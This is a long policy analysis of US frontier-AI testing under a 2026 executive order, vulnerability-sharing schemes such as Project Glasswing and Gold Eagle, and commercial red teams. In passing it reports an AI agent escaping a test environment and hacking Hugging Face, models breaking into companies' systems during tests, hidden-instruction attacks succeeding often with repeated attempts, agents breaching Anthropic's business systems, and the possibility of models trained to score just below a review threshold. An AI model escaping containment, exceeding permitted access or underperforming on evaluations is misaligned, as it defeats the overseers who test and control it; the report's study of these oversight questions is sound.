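The order gives no agency the power to delay a release after an alarming test. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who took 50 days over a 30-day review. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

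### From ninety days to thirty

Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May draft allowed the government 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" in an order that was otherwise much the same.

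Avoiding a 90-day review may have been more than a minor win, because developers replace their models so quickly. An early commentary, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, argues that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Anthropic released its September models only about three months after its June ones, so a 90-day review could have ended just as the successors were ready.

But thirty days may be too short for the testers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists an insufficient review period as a possible weakness of the scheme. A red team needs about 14 weeks to plan and carry out an attack on one British bank. Measuring a model is a different job, much of which computers can run unattended, but someone still has to learn how the model behaves and investigate odd results.

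### Two interventions before the rules existed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from foreign users. On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, according to the analysis firm Stratfor. Both models returned on 1 July.

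Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

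Accounts differ on who chose the small group. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the participants' names with the government, while Stratfor describes them as vetted by the government. OpenAI kept control of its customers if officials only received the list, but if officials could remove names, they were already deciding which companies could use a new product.

According to Transformer, the government's own testing centre played only a minor part in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6, as it had in the controls on Anthropic's models.

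Neither intervention used the procedure in section 3, because it did not exist yet. The Commerce Department relied on its export-control powers, and OpenAI agreed to a request. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how the finished framework works, and better evidence of what a company might expect if it refused to take part.

They also left companies unsure what standard they had to meet. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. A company that knows the standard can test its model and fix problems before asking for a review. A company that doesn't can only ask officials what would satisfy them, and in June the officials may not have known either.

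### The framework stays secret

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those incidents strengthened the case for testing. But a White House official gave Reuters no details of the measurements or of how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

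The White House gave some companies a preview, inviting Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests on 4 August. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out. In a September letter obtained by Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

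The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

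The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy later in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names the cyber director's office, the science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as defendants, but not the NSA. The benchmark is also classified, so the suit may not reveal everything even if it succeeds.

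Two announcements in the autumn added new arrangements but did not explain the one under Executive Order 14409. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House Accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. A developer could not learn from any of these whether the NSA considers its model covered.

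Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The Force could affect section 3, since Bessent's department shares responsibility for the scheme and the NSA belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton oversees. But section 3 does not mention the director of national intelligence, and coordination is not the same as testing models or setting the threshold. The Force might settle disputes like the one in June more quickly, but it might also become one more group competing for the president's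 attention.

### Voluntary or not?

Section 3(c) is the administration's answer to the charge that the order amounts to licensing. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads the clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The Center still thinks the government benchmark is valuable, because any workable mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

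Adam Conner takes the opposite view in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare. He calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has seen the rules and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question became urgent for the British in September. In a fuller version of the argument for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, Conner says the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so its agreement to a request two weeks later is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely.

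Conner is a critic of the administration, and some of the argument rests on distrust of Trump in particular. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already reached much the same conclusion in June. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified but objects to the procedure, and proposes a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote of Congress.

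Section 3(c) limits only how officials may read section 3. It does not restrict the Commerce Department's export controls, which rest on other laws. The order can therefore be accurate in saying that it creates no licence requirement, while a developer still reasonably fears the consequences of releasing a model without the government's approval.

"Licensing" doesn't quite describe the arrangement either, because a company applying for a licence normally knows the criteria, receives a decision and can appeal. Here the criteria are secret and the order provides no appeal, which could make the arrangement more burdensome for a company than a real licence.

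The Congressional Research Service worries about nearly the opposite problem, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps. Both worries can be justified, because pressure works on a large American company with a public product and government contracts, but much less well on a foreign developer or a small team that publishes its model for anyone to download.

For the leading American companies, the scheme is voluntary in law but probably not in practice. This conclusion rests on two episodes in one month, and the finished framework may since have replaced that pressure with a more orderly process. The best test would be for a developer to refuse a request, release a covered model and see whether it suffers retaliation, but neither company tried this in the summer.

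### The NSA as author and judge

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake, so the people who chose the threshold would also judge whether it was right. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will go straight to the public, while a threshold that is too low will delay ordinary models needlessly.

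The NSA also has its own interest in these models, since one that hacks well could help it break into foreign networks. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency could therefore spend 30 days examining a model's dangers while also wanting to use it. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but their terms are not public.

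The case for giving the NSA the job is still strong. Its staff know what a real intrusion requires and can distinguish a model that would help a professional from one that only does well in exercises. They can also build tests from unpublished software flaws and techniques. Publishing those tests would reveal the flaws and techniques to attackers. It would also make the results unreliable, because a developer could train a model on the answers or train it to score just below the threshold. A civilian body with public tests would avoid the NSA's conflict of interest but might miss the abilities that matter most.

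These arguments support keeping the test questions secret, but they hardly apply to the rest of the framework. Foreign hackers would learn nothing useful from knowing how many days are allowed for a reply or which official handles complaints. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the benchmark classified and publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they are likely to be reviewed. A screen based on computing power would sometimes be wrong, since a model trained with little of it may still hack well, but it would warn most companies in time to plan for a review.

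Liu would also leave the final decision to government officials with security clearances, but would have federally funded research centres assess the benchmark first. This would take longer, but it would let someone other than the NSA find an error before it affected a company.

### Who becomes a trusted partner

A bank with early access to a new model could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had the same model. The bank could also cut costs or develop products ahead of a rival without access. Section 3 states the general purpose of early access but contains no criteria for choosing between applicants and no way for a rejected applicant to object.

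Conner describes a hypothetical in which the administration accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in section 3 would prevent this or require anyone to disclose it. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

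Keeping some names private is reasonable, because a list of organisations that hold a powerful unreleased model would show anyone trying to steal access whom to target. But the government could publish its criteria without the list. Liu proposes that NIST write the criteria, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, and base them on an organisation's function. A company that operates part of the power grid could then see why it qualified, and an applicant turned down for poor security would know what to improve.

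Even with criteria, the partner stage assumes that a developer can give a model to some people and withhold it from others. A company that sells access through its own servers can do this easily. An open-source developer could let the NSA test a model and lend it to a few partners under contract, but it would lose all control of the model once it published the weights. Open-source developers therefore have particular reason to want to know how the framework treats them, but few attended the preview.

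### Staff, money and the remaining unknowns

Section 3 has no dedicated funding. The order takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves the resources and the division of technical work unclear. The order's one hiring measure expands recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, but does not reserve any for model testing. Transformer reports that the testing centre at NIST is expected to have a "crucial" role. The centre may therefore do much of the work with about $15 million in 2026 and no full-time director.

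The workload could be considerable. As an illustration, suppose five developers each submit three covered models a year and the government uses all 30 days for each. That would be 450 days of review a year, so on average more than one model would be under test at any time, and several when releases came close together. At that rate, a team that can test only one model at a time would soon have to shorten its tests or make developers wait.

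| Part of the scheme | What the order establishes | What remains undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | The threshold, and how many models have reached it |
| Testers | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up the process | How many people do the testing, and which agency employs them |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | When the 30 days start, and how long the partner stage lasts |
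| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | The criteria, the names, and who decides when the two disagree |
| A worrying result | No power to block release | Whether officials ask for a delay, and on what grounds |
| Cost | Existing budgets | The amount, and who pays for computing |

The last entry affects the quality of the tests. UK AISI has warned that testers with too little computing power can underestimate a model's hacking ability.

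The order also promises the government "access" without defining the term. If the NSA's testers use a model through the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are. If the agency receives a copy, it can test the model on classified networks that the company cannot monitor, but a spy could then steal the model from a second place. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models could become a target. The order requires protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, but without the framework, a developer outside the preview cannot tell whether that protection would be as good as its own.

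## Sharing threats and software flaws through the JCDC, Project Glasswing and the federal clearinghouse

Early access to a model that hacks well protects people only after someone fixes the flaws it finds. That requires confirming that each flaw is real, telling the software's maintainers, writing a patch and getting users to install it.

The US cyber agency CISA has led joint work on threats and software flaws since 2021 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a partnership to search important software for flaws using an unreleased model. In July the Treasury opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The two newer schemes have so far been much better at collecting flaws than at getting them repaired.

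### The JCDC and its AI playbook

CISA launched the JCDC after Congress told it to create an office for joint cyber planning. The first industry members included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon and several security firms. These companies run networks and software that much of the country uses, so they can often spot or block an attack before any agency could. CISA pays its own staff, and the companies contribute their analysts' time. Membership is voluntary, and CISA cannot order a member to share a warning or fix a flaw.

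An early test came in late 2021, when attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs. Many organisations did not know they were using it. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that CISA, companies and others needed months to find and fix the affected software.

In 2024 the JCDC held two exercises on AI incidents. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June. The second, hosted by Scale AI in San Francisco in September, simulated an attack on AI systems in the financial sector. CISA used the lessons to write an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The playbook does not require companies to report anything, but it lists what they should include when they report an incident or a flaw, such as the AI system affected and the attacker's methods. It also explains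 what CISA will do with the report, and companies can mark how widely CISA may share it.

A checklist helps because an attack on a model can leave unfamiliar traces. An analyst who usually investigates hacked servers may not think to ask which training data a company used or what instructions a chatbot received.

Little public evidence exists on how well the JCDC works. In 2024 CISA's advisory committee of outside experts urged the agency to focus the JCDC on operational work and clarify its membership criteria. The same year, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of threat indicators shared through a separate, automated CISA programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The drop suggests that relying on voluntary contributions is risky, but it doesn't measure the JCDC's performance.

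### A law that keeps expiring

Companies hesitate to share a warning if a customer, competitor or regulator could use it against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk by protecting companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information in the approved way, from antitrust claims when rivals cooperate, and from public-records requests for what they shared. The Act also gives some protection from regulatory enforcement, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

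The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, told clients to prepare for a second lapse. The law did lapse again, until 3 February. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, so companies that had kept sharing in October got their protection back, although they could not have known then that they would.

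The current extension of the cyber threat-sharing law expires on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

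It is unclear how much damage the lapses have done. A senior White House official said that without renewal the new clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry sharing group, has not seen much change in sharing, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Both could be right, because the alliance's members already trust one another and have a routine, whereas the clearinghouse asks companies to give details of unfixed flaws to a new government programme.

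Renewal alone would not fix a problem raised by experts GAO consulted, who said AI-specific threats are hard to report because the law predates generative AI, according to Bureaucracy Times. The law clearly covers an ordinary software flaw found by an AI model, but a company would have more trouble deciding whether it covers a trick for getting around a chatbot's refusals.

### CISA with fewer people

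CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the Trump administration also ended an important mechanism for working with companies and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators. This is serious for a body like the JCDC because a company reporting an attack needs to reach someone it trusts who knows its systems. A replacement can learn the procedures in a few weeks but may need years to build those relationships.

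In August 2026 five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to find out exactly what CISA can no longer do after its workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). In November CISA's acting chief told senior staff to treat partnerships as a priority, according to an internal memo (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Making partnerships a priority can redirect the remaining staff, but it does not replace the people who left.

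IFP reported that CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release, although some of the companies CISA was supposed to help already had it. CISA could receive warnings about flaws Mythos had found, but it could not use the model to check them or look for similar flaws in government systems.

### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations whose software or services many others depend on. They included the network equipment maker Cisco, at least one bank, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

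Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing and bore much of the cost. It committed $100 million in usage credits, according to *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026). The credits pay for running the model, the part of the job AI has already made cheap, but they don't pay volunteers to write patches.

The partners searched their own code, and Anthropic used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, describes how open-source flaws were usually handled. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduced the flaw, reassessed its severity, checked for an existing fix and then wrote a detailed report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update.

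Some maintainers asked Anthropic for the raw findings, and it sent 1,129 without checking them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the total reported by then at 1,596, so about 70% of the reports had no human review.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical severity. For the open-source projects, the number fell at every step in the table. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger.

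| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Repaired | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

In May Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still within the 90-day window, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. By September the window had closed for all the flaws reported by 22 May, so it no longer explained the missing repairs. Even if all 421 repairs were for those flaws, nearly three-quarters of the reports had not led to a recorded repair. According to the dashboard's figures, maintainers fixed roughly 22 flaws a week over the summer. At that rate they would need about 20 months to clear the reports they already had, even if Anthropic sent no more.

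Companies fixing their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Business customers used another Claude model, in a separate product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the main reason is that companies can assign paid engineers to their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, several of whom asked Anthropic to slow down.

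### How good were the findings?

People checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. Garrity doubts the 90.6% figure because the later ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than repaired ones (202).

This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. The 247 make up only 9% of the ledger, which is about what a 91% success rate would produce. But maintainers have yet to decide on most of the other entries, so the final success rate could be lower. The curl project fared worse. Of the five findings it received, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

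Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A volunteer with ten reports marked urgent might have to read them all to find that about half could have waited.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic's ledger and dashboard differ by more than 200 in their counts of flaws that maintainers have fixed. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal and sensible, but it doesn't explain that difference.

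In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the patches. That is the right direction, and the company had already begun working with an open-source foundation's project to help maintainers sort reports. But Anthropic still decides who gets help and could end the programme at any time.

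### Is the federal clearinghouse operating?

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Participation by AI companies and infrastructure operators is voluntary. Under the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse should keep organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, find and confirm flaws, decide which matter most, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

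The administration announced Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and prioritising software flaws. But an official told reporters the same day that administrators were still building a system for sharing information about the flaws with the people who needed it without leaks, according to The Record.

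Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes it as CISA's existing platform with added capacity, although officials presented it as new. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports. Analysts at the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, then decide which to take up with the makers of the affected software. Officials also plan to use Mythos to search for flaws, so the government's access to the model seems to have improved since the spring.

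By August critics had several complaints about the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and specializes in how software flaws are reported, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts and that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Moussouris thought a more realistic gain would be stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

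The Glasswing figures suggest that confirming flaws is still a problem for volunteers, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, thought confirmation was becoming less of a problem because companies had learned to separate real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. This may be true of companies with good security teams.

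The Treasury's leadership is also contentious. It has a reason to be involved, since large banks were among the first to use Mythos, but researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years and have no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress gave this job. That would take longer than issuing an order, but it would put the work in an agency whose main purpose is cyber defence.

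Funding is another weakness. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. The White House says the clearinghouse uses existing resources, so its analysts are probably taken from other work. Several industry groups have also started their own hubs, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw may now have to choose among several places to report it.

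Records of so many unrepaired flaws are a target for attackers. An intruder who broke into VINCE could steal a list of ways into software used across the country. Anthropic's roughly 23,600 unreported findings pose a similar risk, although many may be minor or wrong. Faster reporting would reduce that number but give more work to maintainers who are already behind.

The administration has not published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received or how many have been repaired because of it. Moussouris recommended recording a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

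### The planned AI information-sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Many industries already have such centres. Banks, for example, use theirs to warn one another about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the AI centre, working with the National Cyber Director and the testing centre at NIST. As far as the public record shows, the AI centre was still a plan in early December 2026.

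The centre's purpose overlaps with Gold Eagle's, but Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, while the centre was meant to warn critical industries about threats to AI security. If criminals found a way to make a hospital's AI assistant reveal patient records, there might be no single software flaw to patch, but other hospitals would still want to know about the attack.

AI developers already share some information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats through a private channel run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Meserole's (2026) testimony to Congress on its behalf. Such a channel can work quickly because its members understand the technology. Most hospitals and utilities are customers of those members, though, and would need someone to turn a technical warning into advice they could follow.

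### Who installs the patch?

When many software flaws emerge at once, large companies can use AI to write patches and assign more engineers to check them, but a rural hospital or a town's water company may have only one person looking after all its computers.

Suppose the person responsible for patching at a water company installs 20 urgent patches a month and spends four hours on each, including testing. That takes 80 hours, or about half of a full-time job. One recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. If every supplier did the same, the work would grow to more than 400 hours a month, enough for two and a half full-time employees. One person could not keep up, so the company would remain exposed to publicly known flaws that already had fixes.

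Waiting is also dangerous. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch appeared, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA has ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, but it has no such power over private hospitals. Fixing some industrial equipment also requires shutting it down or replacing it.

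Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools and services, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But a better scanner alone would give the water company's one technician a longer list of flaws to fix. The company would benefit more from someone to install the patches, or from a supplier that installs them automatically and takes responsibility for any damage.

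Good prioritisation can also save a lot of work. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has called for "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If Gold Eagle could tell the water company that only three of its 100 patches mattered that month, the technician could install them in a day and a half. To give that advice, however, the clearinghouse would have to know what equipment the company uses, and CISA has fewer people than before to find out.

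Many attacks on small organisations do not need a new software flaw. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. A competent technician might have prevented the attack with a few hours' work, whereas a clearinghouse for software flaws would not have helped.

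## Commercial red teams hired by AI companies

AI developers can hire private testers without waiting for government involvement. A small group of firms offers to test models, networks, or both by attacking them. These firms can pay market salaries and start quickly, but the developer usually decides what they may attack and how much of the results becomes public. British banks also hire private testers, but a regulator accredits those firms and can demand to see their drafts.

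### What the firms sell

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells red teaming, model evaluations, security assessments and audits to frontier developers and governments. Scale AI builds tests for public and private customers. Gray Swan, which ran the 2025 attack contest with UK AISI, looks for ways around models' safeguards. Cathedral, a start-up a few months old, sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies use it.

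A firm needs early access to a model to test it, and permission and agreed limits to attack a network. Contracts and fees are mostly private. Gekker and colleagues say only that companies can generally hire a red team to imitate organised criminals or some leading state groups, and that this is often expensive.

The public sees this work mainly through the system cards that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's April 2025 card for its o3 and o4-mini models described tests by Irregular, which then had a different name. The firm tested how well the models could avoid detection, attack a simulated network, and find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported results on a set of Gray Swan attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. A single attempt worked about one time in twenty, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded about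 a third of the time, so a short test can make a model look much safer than it is.

In both cases the developer published the findings in its own document. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting that the company's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If a card left out an important weakness that UK AISI had found, the institute could say so itself, but a hired firm in the same position would probably need its client's permission.

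### A chemistry test from Scale AI

Scale's agreement with the US testing centre, announced in February 2025, is a CRADA, so the government cannot pay the company. The first result came twenty months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse.

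Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models' handling of risk was more worrying than their scores. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts' assessments, and they usually answered even after identifying that the information could be misused. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

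The scores don't measure how much a model would help a novice. Someone who receives ten answers, five of them wrong, may be unable to tell which five to trust. To measure how much the model helps, testers would have to give people a task and compare those who had the model with those who did not.

Scale and the government divided the work sensibly. The government chose chemistry, and Scale supplied people who knew how to build a test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said decisions based on the results were up to the government. He also said that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale may have done the first test without government payment partly in the hope of selling later ones.

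The conflict of interest is more serious. Scale also works for AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, is a large shareholder. Fenkell said the questions have to stay secret because models learn the answers to widely available tests. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to score well without making it safer. No public evidence suggests that Scale has leaked any, but the government shouldn't have to rely on Scale's word.

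NIST could check this cheaply by commissioning twice as many questions as it needs, selecting half at random and making sure that only its own staff keep copies of that half. If a model did much better on the half Scale kept, NIST would have reason to investigate. With 300 questions in each half and scores around 60%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than eight percentage points. The check would still depend on Scale deleting its copies of NIST's half, so it would be better to have an independent author write that half.

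### Irregular helps write an agenda for its own market

The 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues has twelve authors. Three work for Irregular, and two of those three founded the company and own shares in it. The agenda calls for detailed standards for top-tier red teaming, procedures for auditing AI companies, wider security standards and public-private partnerships. According to its disclosure, all four match services Irregular sells and could enlarge the company's market, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop used to produce the rankings.

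RAND, which employed five of the authors when they did the work, organised the review meant to correct for this. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected and gave them the full disclosure before they started. The reviewers had to consider whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the companies involved, and whether the evidence justified the recommendations.

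That is a good procedure, and more than many industry papers receive. However, reviewers can more easily judge the ideas they are given than notice a good one that nobody proposed. The groups were also small, with fourteen people in the workshop and seven others estimating how hard each project would be, so a few different opinions could have moved a project several places.

Parts of the content run against Irregular's interests, which gives some reassurance. The authors write that government red teams with access to real intelligence can provide better assessments than commercial ones. They also want auditors to stay out of advisory work for the companies they audit, so any firm that does both would lose some business. Red-team standards came second for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The case for standards looks sound, but a government deciding how much testing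 to make compulsory should get the estimate from someone who doesn't sell testing.

### Cathedral gets into Anthropic

Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral in 2026. That October, the company disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

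The agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and had reached some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached the company's source code, the model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

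凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of The Washington Post's reporting, gives more detail on the dispute. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside suppliers' products. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 12-hour figure, which may cover only the successful attack. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimised its access to data.

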